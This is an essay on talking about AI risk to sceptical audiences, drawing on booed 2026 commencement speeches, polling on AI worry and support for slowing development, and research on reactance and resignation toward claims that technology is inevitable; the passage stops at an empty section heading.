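# Talking about AI risk to people who do not want to hear that technological change cannot be stopped

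## What people are told about AI, and what they refuse to hear

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what the technology can do, where its developers are taking it and what could go wrong. Immediate harms are those that people already face or expect soon, such as lost jobs, fraud, bias or harm to children. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the talk about both includes the claim that AI is coming whatever anyone wants, which many people resent hearing. Many are also sceptical. They may doubt the warning, the proposed remedy or the speaker, and someone who doubts one of these can easily accept the other two.

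In May 2026, several speakers at American university graduations told large audiences that AI was about to change their lives, and some of those audiences booed.

### Three speeches

Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the property developer Tavistock, spoke on 8 May to arts, humanities and communication graduates of the University of Central Florida. She told them that change can be daunting and that "the rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution". The crowd murmured, paused and then booed, and one person yelled "AI SUCKS!", 404 Media reported in *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. Caulfield turned round and asked what had happened. When she said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years ago, the graduates cheered. They jeered again when she added that AI was now in the palm of everyone's hand,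 according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

The next day Scott Borchetta, who runs the record company Big Machine, told graduates of Middle Tennessee State University that "AI is rewriting production as we sit here". They booed. According to KVPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), he answered "Deal with it" and, as the noise continued, told them to do something about it and make the tool work for them. The student newspaper, MTSU Sidelines, also quoted him as saying "Hear me now or pay me later", and reported his assurance that great content and storytelling would stay valuable and that AI would not change that. The newspaper quoted nobody who had booed. In a statement printed by Government Technology, a university representative referred to students' concerns about AI and their careers. Those concerns may explain the booing, but this account comes from the university,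 not the students.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, got the worst reception, at the University of Arizona on 15 May. He began by saying that the tools his generation built had also isolated people and "degraded the public square". According to Thubron's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI-heavy graduation speech goes badly*, the crowd was already booing, and the boos grew louder when he reached AI. He said that it would touch every profession, classroom, hospital and relationship. He stopped to say that he could hear the crowd, described their fear that "the future has already been written", and called that fear rational. Most reports quoted what he said next: "The question is not whether artificial intelligence will shape the world. It will." The question, he said, was whether the graduates would help to shape it. The University of Arizona's *Thousands celebrate the newest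 graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026) includes the passage but omits the booing.

### What the graduates gave as reasons

Work came up most often. In *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI* (2026), Madison Fuentes, a new creative writing graduate of the University of Central Florida, told News 6 that students accepted that AI exists but found it hard that it was taking job opportunities away from them. "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" she asked. Her classmate Dillon Delaney did not boo but understood those who did. In the Miami Herald's *UCF graduates boo 'tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*, he complained of platitudes and of a property executive whose career had little to do with what the graduates had studied.

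Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate on her way to law school, had a different complaint. She told the Associated Press that her university discouraged students from using AI and penalised them when they did, then gave them a champion of AI as their speaker. She compared the speech to a very long advertisement for Gemini, Google's AI model. Sami Wargo, who booed an AI specialist from Adobe at Marquette University in Milwaukee, had applied for around 30 jobs without getting one. In many of the job descriptions, employers asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned her from using it.

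Students elsewhere who sympathised with the booing raised concerns beyond jobs. KVPR quotes Maggie Simmons, due to graduate from the University of Denver, on damage to the planet and to Black and minority communities, and on the lack of regulation. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, objected that AI was making billionaires richer.

Reporters quoted only a handful of people, and nobody polled the stadium crowds. Still, none of those quoted denied that AI would change working life. Fuentes, Wargo and Gill were upset because they thought it was already doing so.

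### Why the booing does not isolate the message

Graduates may have booed because speakers told them AI was unstoppable, but the speeches cannot establish this, and a few of them count against it. The opinion post *Why New College Graduates Keep Booing AI Boosterism and Inevitability Rhetoric* gives this explanation in its title, though its text also blames universities for their mixed messages about using AI.

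Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, spoke at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on the same weekend as the trouble in Florida. His message was at least as firm as Schmidt's. Societies that retreat from technology "do not stop progress", he said in remarks printed in NVIDIA's *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution* (2026); they only give up the chance to shape it. Carnegie Mellon also quotes him urging the graduates to "help shape what comes next", which is nearly what Schmidt would say a week later. Yet a Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint (2026), judged him popular with the crowd. Huang had won big cheers early on by saying that AI started at Carnegie Mellon. A similar forecast also sounds different to people who expect to profit from AI, and the columnist pointed out that the university's alumni typically earn more than $100,000 a year in their first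 five years of work, about twice as much as Central Florida's.

The comparison also fails in the other direction, since audiences booed speakers who stressed human choice or made no prediction. At Marquette, the Adobe specialist Chris Duffey told graduates that they alone could decide what should be done with innovation. Wargo and others still booed; students had petitioned for another speaker beforehand. At Glendale Community College, outside Phoenix, a new AI system read wrong names and skipped some graduates altogether. The audience booed when the president explained that AI was reading the names.

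Schmidt's case is the most tangled, because people in the stadium might have booed him for any of several reasons. Weeks before the ceremony, student groups began a petition against him, citing a lawsuit in which a former girlfriend and business partner alleges sexual assault and harassment. His attorney calls the claims "false and defamatory". The Arizona Daily Star reported that the petition had more than 1,260 signatures two days before he spoke, and that the groups were asking people to boo or turn their backs on the stage. One organiser had also told the newspaper that she disagreed with Google's AI policies and its work for the US military, so even the earlier protest was partly about AI. Malone recalled people around her shouting about the Epstein files, the investigative records on the late financier Jeffrey Epstein's sex-trafficking network, where Schmidt's name appears. The newspaper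 noted that national reports found little or no direct interaction between the two men in those files.

Changes within a single speech are better evidence, because the speaker and the audience stay the same. Sacolick (2026), a business consultant who was there to watch his son graduate, heard a minority boo when Schmidt was introduced and the booing get louder each time Schmidt mentioned AI. Caulfield's audience booed one sentence about AI and cheered another within moments. So the subject mattered in both speeches. Neither case shows whether people disliked AI or disliked being told that it cannot be avoided, and people who came to boo may have been waiting for a cue.

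Ronny Chieng, a comedian and a host of *The Daily Show*, told Harvard's graduating class in late May that "the mission of your generation is to destroy AI". *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) reported loud applause. The applause is equally consistent with audiences liking to hear that they can refuse the future and with audiences enjoying a comedian who swears about something they dislike. Chieng also made an exception for research in medicine and physics (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

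These are also the ceremonies that made the news. Schlott (2026) wrote in a newspaper column, *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, that at least 25 graduating classes heard some version of an AI speech, so the three viral clips, which are the loudest cases, may not be typical.

### Forecast, instruction and warning

Part of the trouble is that speakers tend to run three messages together: a forecast that AI will transform life, an instruction to adapt, and a warning that AI may do great harm. Each needs its own support. Even if the forecast is sound, the instruction can be bad advice or come from someone with no standing to give it. The warning depends on some forecast of what AI will be able to do, since AI that never became very capable could not do great harm. But someone who accepts the warning need not conclude that people should adapt. They may conclude that companies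 should build AI more slowly or leave some kinds of it unbuilt.

Schmidt gave the graduates both a forecast and an instruction. In a passage quoted by Aftermath, he said the coming change "will require each of us to adapt in ways that we cannot yet anticipate", and he hoped that they would engage anyway. Borchetta's "Deal with it" was only an instruction. It would suit someone who denies that production is changing, but the graduates whom reporters interviewed that month did not deny this. Speakers who respond to booing with more proof of how powerful AI is are very likely answering a doubt that their audience does not have.

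The distinction also removes a supposed puzzle. Fortune (2026) called students' attitudes seemingly paradoxical, since many who boo AI also use it. A person can use a tool to get through coursework, expect employers to demand it, and still refuse to be told by an executive to climb aboard. (Schmidt's own image was a seat on a rocket ship: "You just get on.")

The three booed speeches contained almost no warnings. Schmidt's regrets concerned the internet and social media, and none of the reported remarks raised existential risk. Chieng warned of an immediate harm, that heavy reliance on chatbots weakens thinking, and the crowd was on his side. A speaker can therefore learn something from the graduation season about how young Americans respond to forecasts and instructions from executives, but almost nothing about how they would respond to a sober warning of catastrophe.

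### Frames, and how to test them

A frame is the choice of what to stress, which words to use and whom to show as responsible when presenting an issue. "The next industrial revolution" is a frame that stresses scale and historical precedent and mentions no person or company. Inevitability framing presents a technology's development or adoption as something that will happen whatever people choose. This is a stronger claim than a confident forecast, because someone can predict that most firms will adopt AI and still recognize that managers will make that choice and that others might regulate them.

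Schmidt took for granted that AI would shape the world but left open how. He told the graduates that the future "gets built", in legislatures as well as laboratories, and that they should not surrender their agency by believing it settled. Journalists can also make change sound more inevitable than the speaker did. Borchetta said that the music industry would change "in a heartbeat", and FOX 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech* (2026) summarised him as warning that rapid technological change is unavoidable.

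To find out whether "It will" provokes people, researchers would have to change those words and keep everything else the same. A survey experiment does roughly this by assigning people at random to different messages and comparing their answers. One group might read Schmidt's paragraph as he gave it, while another reads a version, also under his name, in which AI's influence depends on what voters and companies decide. Random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same share of worried job-seekers and of people who already dislike Schmidt, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the wording. The experiment is less realistic than a live speech, because reading alone at a screen is unlike sitting among thousands of classmates who have started to boo. Answering a questionnaire is also a weaker reaction than walking out, as around 200 Stanford graduates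 did in June during a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Fortune (2026) reported. But researchers can use an experiment to test a particular explanation, such as reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to take away one's freedom, which they cannot do by observing a stadium crowd.

### Two ways to get the risk wrong

A speaker who wants to avoid being booed can fail by dismissing the risk. Caulfield's speech leaned this way. The Miami Herald described it as dwelling on how people often doubt new technologies that then succeed. That may be fair as history, but it treats worry about one's own job as nerves, and a writing graduate cannot tell from the success of earlier machines whether anyone will hire her. Saying nothing about AI is a politer way of dismissing the risk. Schlott argued that nobody knows where the technology is headed and that all the talk was filling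 graduates with dread. That is a reasonable complaint about the speeches, but silence would still have left Wargo wondering what "collaborate with AI" means.

The opposite failure is to present catastrophe as certain. Nobody knows that it is, and people who believe a disaster is bound to happen have no reason to act. No speaker that May did this in earnest, though Chieng joked that the day was "Terminator 2 Judgment Day". People who think the danger is grave can be tempted to do it when their audience is unmoved. They would then be telling the audience that the decision has already been made, as does the executive who promises that everything will turn out well.

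## Finding out what the audience already believes

American audiences that boo a speaker or stay politely silent usually still see danger in AI. Several polls in September and October 2026, taken after a run of warnings from people inside the industry, found most Americans uneasy about AI. Many also distrust the people who run AI companies, or doubt that anyone in power will act.

### How worried people are

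The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter at about the right pace. Majorities of both Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) said "too quickly". September's headlines probably do not fully explain this, because *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found much the same in Britain the previous December, when 65% of 2,911 adults surveyed said AI was developing too fast and 2% said too slowly.

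Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was 53% in the September edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So opinion of AI had worsened before the autumn's warnings, which did not visibly worsen it further.

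Figures on human extinction vary more, because pollsters ask about it in different ways. The London research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though people who see a moderate risk do not necessarily fear it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate several risks in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post on 9–13 October, and only 33% rated extinction a high one, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

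These results are more consistent than they look. Without "moderate", the Politico figure drops to 37%, close to the 33% in the October poll. Roughly a third of Americans seem to think the danger is grave, and many more think it is real but smaller. About a quarter (25% in Quinnipiac's poll) have little or no concern. A speaker who quotes the 63% or the 73% without the wording overstates how alarmed people are, and a sceptic who quotes only the 33% understates it.

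Extinction also came last among the five risks that The Pulse of NH listed. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). Of Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

An audience's age is a poor guide to what it believes about AI. In the October poll, Americans under 30 were more likely than those over 40 to call AI bad for society (65% against 53%). In Britain, Stone found that older people were more concerned (78% of those aged 55 and over, against 63% of those aged 18 to 24). Whether pensioners or students will be calmer may therefore depend on the country.

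### Stop, slow or steer

A speaker can know that people are worried without knowing what they want done. They might want to stop a line of development, slow it, or steer it by changing its direction or the conditions attached to it. Poll results depend heavily on which of these options the pollster offers.

To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which respondents could say either that AI was already advanced enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for the sake of "significant benefits". In the US, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. Support for a pause was similar in the five other countries polled, from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. But the pause option combines two opinions, so neither choice fits someone who finds today's AI disappointing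 but thinks a better version would be dangerous. Some of the "don't knows" may be people in that position.

Quinnipiac offered four choices, and the most popular was a middle way. Of those polled, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September had a similar result. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common answer was to slow down. Yet most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China does. A person can hold both views by wanting American companies to go more slowly than they do now but still stay ahead. A speaker who asks for a slowdown should therefore expect even people who like the idea to ask about China.

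Steering AI attracts the widest agreement. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. It is fair to conclude from these polls that most Americans want AI developed more slowly and under firmer rules, but not that most want to stop it.

### What people want and what they expect

Many people expect AI to be developed less carefully than they would like. The clearest evidence is a survey of 2,000 American adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published as the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In it, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But around half expected companies to develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal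 safeguards".

The institute that sponsored the poll campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and a large majority for a pause helps its case. Its question also included a condition that is hard to argue with, proof of safety, and respondents had first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The 48% in Politico's poll is probably the safer figure for general use, because that question also mentioned the benefits of continuing. The finding about expectations is less suspect, because a campaign gains less from showing that its supporters expect to lose.

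Based on the two totals alone, at least about 14% of adults (64 plus 50, minus 100), or one in seven, want a pause but expect the opposite. The share could be as high as about half.

People can also expect fast development without thinking that nothing could prevent it, as two interviews the Associated Press conducted alongside its poll suggest. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that the government is "just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She expects inaction but blames politicians for it, which makes sense only if they could act. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving lorries, said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know" and added that AI was going to evolve. Both might tell a pollster that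 they expect few safeguards.

The figures above measure what people want and what they expect, so they cannot show how many believe that AI is unstoppable. A pollster would have to ask whether anyone could stop it, and preferably who could.

Live Science claimed in the headline of *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* that readers believe it is too late to stop AI, but it based that claim on the comments under the article. In its poll of 1,787 readers, 46% said that we must stop AI development now and another 30% would delay it until proper safeguards exist. Neither the comments nor the poll can represent the public, because readers chose whether to take part. People with strong feelings had the most reason to do so, and nobody knows how those who took part differ from those who did not respond. Ten times as many responses would not fix this. Pollsters such as NORC choose at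 random whom to invite, which is why they can validly report a margin of error.

### Five kinds of doubt

People who are uneasy about AI can still reject a talk about its dangers. They may think that AI is overhyped, that catastrophe is far-fetched, that the speaker has a vested interest, that nothing can be done, or that the benefits outweigh the risk. One person can hold several of these beliefs, and answering one often does not address the others.

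Deepak, a senior engineer in one of Stone's focus groups, thought AI was overhyped. He called it "statistical pattern matching" and said that "the word 'intelligence' is marketing". This looks like a minority view among the American public. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, and only 8% said it was moving more slowly. But 76% said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, so a listener whose chatbot makes things up has reason from everyday experience to think AI is overhyped.

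Someone can be very impressed by AI and still believe that catastrophe is far-fetched. Across the six countries in a Politico poll, between 22% and 33% of respondents rated AI's threat to humanity as very low or non-existent, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll.

The best evidence on the reasoning behind this doubt comes from experts and other podcast guests. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It used several language models to break each argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. The models then paired optimists' arguments with pessimists' to identify root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements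 were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts and only 11.1% were about values.

One example pairs Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the dangers are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent machine. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Telling LeCun that extinction would be terrible would not address anything he disputes.

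Koçak and colleagues studied people who talk about AI for a living or close to it, and used models to compare speakers, most of whom had never answered each other. Members of the public may reason differently, or may not have thought much about AI risk. Still, the result suggests that when a listener calls catastrophe far-fetched, the speaker can usefully ask which step in the scenario seems implausible before giving more reasons to care about the outcome.

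Suspicion of the speaker needs no view about the technology. In Quinnipiac's September poll 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Stone's focus groups extended the suspicion to politicians. Rory, a clinician in the National Health Service, said that the governing Labour Party's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". This doubt combines easily with the belief in hype, since a listener may hear a warning about all-powerful AI as one more boast from the people selling it. (Whom audiences do trust is a matter for choosing the speaker.)

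Theusch's remark comes closest to the view that nothing can be done, which people hold for different reasons. Some think that rivalry between countries or the technology itself makes control impossible. Others think governments could act but will not, or will do it badly. The second belief is very common in Britain, where Stone found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Chioma, a policy researcher in the focus groups, argued that if only government can make the rules, people have to demand a government capable of making them, and that giving up on rules "would be surrender". Explaining that AI can be controlled in principle would not address the doubts of most of that 80%, who want to know why this government would do it.

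The remaining doubters may accept everything the speaker says about the danger and still think the benefits are worth it. In the October poll, 50% of Americans called AI good for them personally and 42% called it good for society, which shows why this view is plausible to many. More evidence of risk may not move such a person, because part of the dispute is about how to weigh gains for some against losses for others. Koçak and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio, who agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and about what is owed to people hurt by a change that is good on average. Evidence might eventually settle the first question but cannot settle the second.

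### Six groups in one country

Stone sorted British adults by their attitudes to AI, such as how concerned and excited they were, whom they trusted and who they thought would gain. He arrived at six groups. (The Seismic Foundation, which works on how the public hears about AI, divides audiences differently.)

| Group in Stone | Share of adults | Attitudes and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% have used AI; 58% are excited; 54% think the pace about right |
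| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% have used AI; 42% are excited and 46% concerned; 38% trust the government on AI |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% have used AI; 81% are concerned; 10% trust the government to control it |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 44% have used AI; 24% cannot say whether they are excited or concerned |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% are concerned; 89% think the pace too fast; 3% trust the government to control AI |
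| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 31% have used AI; 83% are concerned; 67% are 55 or older |

In three of these groups, which together make up about 60% of adults, more than four people in five are concerned, but the groups would need quite different talks. Pragmatic Sceptics use AI constantly and would be bored by an introduction to it. Disengaged Traditionalists mostly have not used it, and Stone expects them to take an interest only when it affects their daily lives. Deepak, who thinks "intelligence" is a marketing word, appears in the report as a voice of the Pragmatic Sceptics, so people who think AI is overhyped can belong to a group that is mostly worried about it.

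Stone writes that his groups predict opinions about AI better than any demographic trait does, but this is partly because he formed the groups from such opinions. His figures give mixed support to his suggestion that knowing about AI may make people more worried. People who have used AI are nearly three times as likely to be excited about it as those who have not, and graduates are somewhat less concerned than others (63% against 72%). The survey supports the conclusion that experience with AI does little to determine how concerned people are, since three groups use AI at almost identical rates but the concerned share in them ranges from 27% to 81%. A speaker therefore has no good reason to expect that explaining how AI works will either reassure or alarm an audience.

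### Questions that tell the doubts apart

Polls describe populations, and the forty people in a library meeting room may be nothing like the average. The easiest way to find out what they believe is to ask them before the talk begins, since anything the speaker says first will influence their answers. Written answers are better than a show of hands, because people look around before they raise their own. The questions should not hint at a right answer.

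1. "Ten years from now, what do you think AI will be able to do that it can't do today?" People who answer "not much" think it overhyped, and a warning that begins with superintelligence will lose them in its first sentence.
2. "Suppose it does become much more capable. What is the worst thing that could realistically happen, and what would have to go wrong first?" Those who stop at fraud or lost jobs may find catastrophe far-fetched. The second half of the question shows which step they do not believe.
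3. "Whose word would you take on this, and whose would you ignore?" If the speaker's own profession or employer turns up in the second list, it is better to know.
4. "If most people wanted AI to slow down, could anyone make that happen? Who, and what would get in the way?" An answer about China or the technology points to a belief that control is impossible. An answer about politicians or lobbyists points to a belief that nobody will try.
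5. "What would you or your family lose if it did slow down?" People with a ready answer, such as a medical treatment or a tool they depend on at work, are the likeliest to think the benefits outweigh the risk.

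## Why "it cannot be stopped" provokes anger, acceptance or withdrawal

The graduates who booed in May were angry, and their anger may be reactance, a defence of threatened freedom. People can also respond in other ways to hearing that something unwelcome is certain. Some rationalise it, coming to view it more favourably because it seems certain. Others resign themselves to it, still disliking it but no longer trying to prevent it because action seems useless.

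Suppose an agency tells a translator that within two years AI will write every first draft. She has always assumed she could decide how to work. If she feels reactance, she sees the announcement as a threat to that freedom. The freedom then matters more to her, and she tries to regain it by arguing, refusing to use the software or deciding that her manager is incompetent.

Rationalisation starts from the belief that the change will happen whatever she does. Hating something permanent every working day is unpleasant, and since she can't alter the change she alters her opinion of it. She begins to notice that first drafts were always the dull part. In resignation she is just as sure that the change is coming, but she still thinks it will ruin the work. She stops saying so in meetings because nothing ever comes of it. She has lost her sense of efficacy, the belief that a response would work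 and that oneself or one's group could carry it out. (Fear appeals, messages that describe a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour, also depend heavily on this belief.)

Her manager would find it hard to tell rationalisation from resignation, since in both cases she stops complaining and uses the software. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports interviews with people whose usage could likewise be mistaken for enthusiasm. They had built AI deeply into their daily lives and had no plans to change how they used it. Many felt more capable for it, yet as a group they did not lean towards very positive views of AI. Elsa, an actor, writer and support worker in Germany, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

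### Speed limits and mobile phones

Theories of reactance and rationalisation predict opposite reactions to the same restriction. In a 1966 experiment that showed reactance, people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. Other research finds that people rationalise, defending arrangements they are stuck with. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the reaction depends on whether the restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent.

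They first tested this online with 76 undergraduates. All read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the legislation would definitely come into effect. A third read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

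Students who thought the law certain viewed it more favourably than those who had read only the safety advice (a standardised coefficient of 0.26, where 0 would mean no difference). Students who thought it merely likely viewed it less favourably (−0.18), although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from the frequent drivers, whose coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40, both statistically significant. Students who seldom drove showed neither effect, which would make sense if people defend something, or accept losing it, only when they use it.

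Another explanation is that students inferred that a law certain to pass was a good one, since it had presumably met little opposition. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues recruited 258 American residents for a second study, about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Three groups read that the ban was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to pass, and a fourth read only about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Half of each group read about the United States and half about India. Americans could infer as much about the merits of such bans from one that was certain to pass in India as from one at home, but the Indian ban would not restrict their own freedom.

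Participants then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind being unable to. Those who expected a certain ban at home cared less about it than Americans who had read of no ban. Those who expected only a likely ban cared more than the no-ban group, with no detectable difference between those told that the chance of officials voting it down was "quite small" and those told it was "reasonable". These differences did not appear when the ban was in India. Participants had read only a few lines of text, yet the interaction between the ban's certainty and its location accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers left over after their separate effects, as calculated from the published test statistics.

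The groups were small, about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because Laurin and colleagues predicted it and found it twice with different restrictions. Both studies measured attitudes minutes after people had read about a law, so they can't show what people would think after living with it for a year.

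### From a speed limit to a technology

If AI worked like these laws, a speaker who convinced an audience that it was certain would make them like it better, and one who left even a slim doubt would make them like it less. Both effects would be strongest in people with the most to lose. An executive who wants AI accepted would then do well to call it unstoppable, provided that people believed him. Someone who wants them to resist it would have good reason to avoid saying so, and would not need to exaggerate the chances of success, since in the phone study a small chance provoked as much resistance as a larger one. (With groups of 32, though, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.)

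According to the theory, a listener's reaction depends on how certain they think the outcome is. A student who hears "It will" but doubts it is in the same position as the drivers who expected a vote. This makes the theory hard to apply after the event, because it can fit any crowd if we assume that those who booed had doubts and those who clapped had none. Neither reaction supports the theory unless somebody asked the listeners beforehand how settled they thought the matter was.

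A speed limit also differs from AI in that it is a single rule, brought into force by a known authority on a known date, and it takes away one definite thing. AI comes in pieces from many companies and gives people new abilities as well as threatening old ones, so it is much less clear which freedom a listener would be defending. The stakes differ too. Laurin and colleagues suggest that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, and give the example of a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. Losing one's career might come close to that for some people, and it is hard to imagine anyone rationalising human extinction.

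A law restricting AI would be much more like the speed limit than AI itself is. If the results carry over to such laws, people who use a chatbot every day would value the chatbot more while a limit on it was being debated, then accept the limit once it had definitely passed. Supporters of a slowdown may therefore face the strongest opposition before the vote, and opinion at that point might not predict how people would feel about the rule afterwards. This is speculative, but it requires fewer assumptions than applying the studies to the claim that "AI is coming".

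Other findings on reactance suggest why talk of an unstoppable technology might be especially provoking. *Don't touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, reviews some evidence that people react more strongly at first to demands they consider illegitimate than to legitimate ones. It also cites the view of Jack Brehm, who developed reactance theory, that people are unlikely to react against a loss they know is temporary and exceptional. Speakers who say a technology will permanently change everything cannot reassure people in this way. Reactance is also more likely when a demand seems to come from a person or something like a person, as it does when an executive gives a speech.

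### Young people who see the future as closed

People worried about giving up in the face of technology long before chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, an essay from an earlier wave of excitement about computers, criticized proclamations of inevitability for often lapsing into fatalism. One of its targets was the economist Lester Thurow, who had described technological change as a "tectonic force" that people must obey and can at best exploit.

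Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, think that something similar is happening to teenagers, and call it "AI resignation". They mean a sense that AI is overpowering and inevitable, and that one has little power to shape the future. They trace it to four conflicts:

- Pupils enjoy their apps and chatbots, but feel dependent on them and fear being left out if they stop. One boy had noticed that he was never bored any more, because he always reached for TikTok: "Like, what else am I supposed to do?"
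- ChatGPT makes schoolwork easy and leaves them doubting that they learn anything. "I think we're all just getting dumber," said one.
- They set limits on their screen time, switch the limits off again and blame themselves.
- They hope for a good career but expect AI to take it. One pupil had always wanted to be an architect and no longer knew, "because AI will probably be able to do that soon anyways".

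Earlier writers had described a narrower version of this. Studies of online privacy found people who knew the risks and wanted to control their data, but thought it impossible. Researchers called this "digital resignation" or "privacy cynicism" and regarded it as a sensible way of coping with companies that hold all the power. Siebold and colleagues extend the idea from personal data to the future as a whole, and argue that resignation benefits the companies. When people keep using systems they distrust, or stop imagining that technology could be different, they help bring about the future the companies predicted. This makes the prediction more believable, which leads more people to give up.

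The circle is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The paper is conceptual and uses the philosopher Michel Foucault's ideas to interpret what German pupils aged 15 to 18 said in workshops that the researchers held in 2024 and 2025. It doesn't count how many felt resigned or compare these pupils with others who had heard less about AI's inevitability. The workshops covered topics such as data protection and stories about AI, and may have encouraged the gloom that pupils expressed. Two of the four conflicts are also mostly about phones and social media, and a teenager could feel both without having heard that AI is unstoppable. The would-be architect is the best example of what the paper sets out to explain, since his doubts concern a forecast and he is already changing his plans because of it.

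*Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson, 2026) reports similar feelings among adults. The researchers interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and civil society. They expected the interviewees to deny the risks, but mostly found reluctant acceptance. People knew about the threats to jobs and privacy but pushed them into the background because they saw no alternative. One asked, "Why expend the effort?"

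Each participant also read a story about an AI disaster and answered the same questions before and after it. Average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33 on a ten-point scale, while support for stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42. The study had no control group, so Meier and colleagues cannot say how much of the change the story caused, and they call the study exploratory. (The published medians include halves, which 13 whole-number answers cannot produce, so at least one person's answers are probably missing.) Even before reading the story, people who saw no point in doing anything themselves were strongly in favour of government action. People who are resigned about their own power may therefore still want political action, and a speaker who assumes they are indifferent could miss this.

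Resignation does more damage in people who could act. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found an assumption of inevitability throughout. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, yet argued that attempts to pause its development were unfeasible. According to the paper, belief in inevitability led him to that conclusion, and the belief also makes a legislator's job easier. Both claims are interpretations of a transcript, and a senator could also consider a pause unfeasible because too few colleagues would vote for it.

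### Does gloom about jobs make people withdraw?

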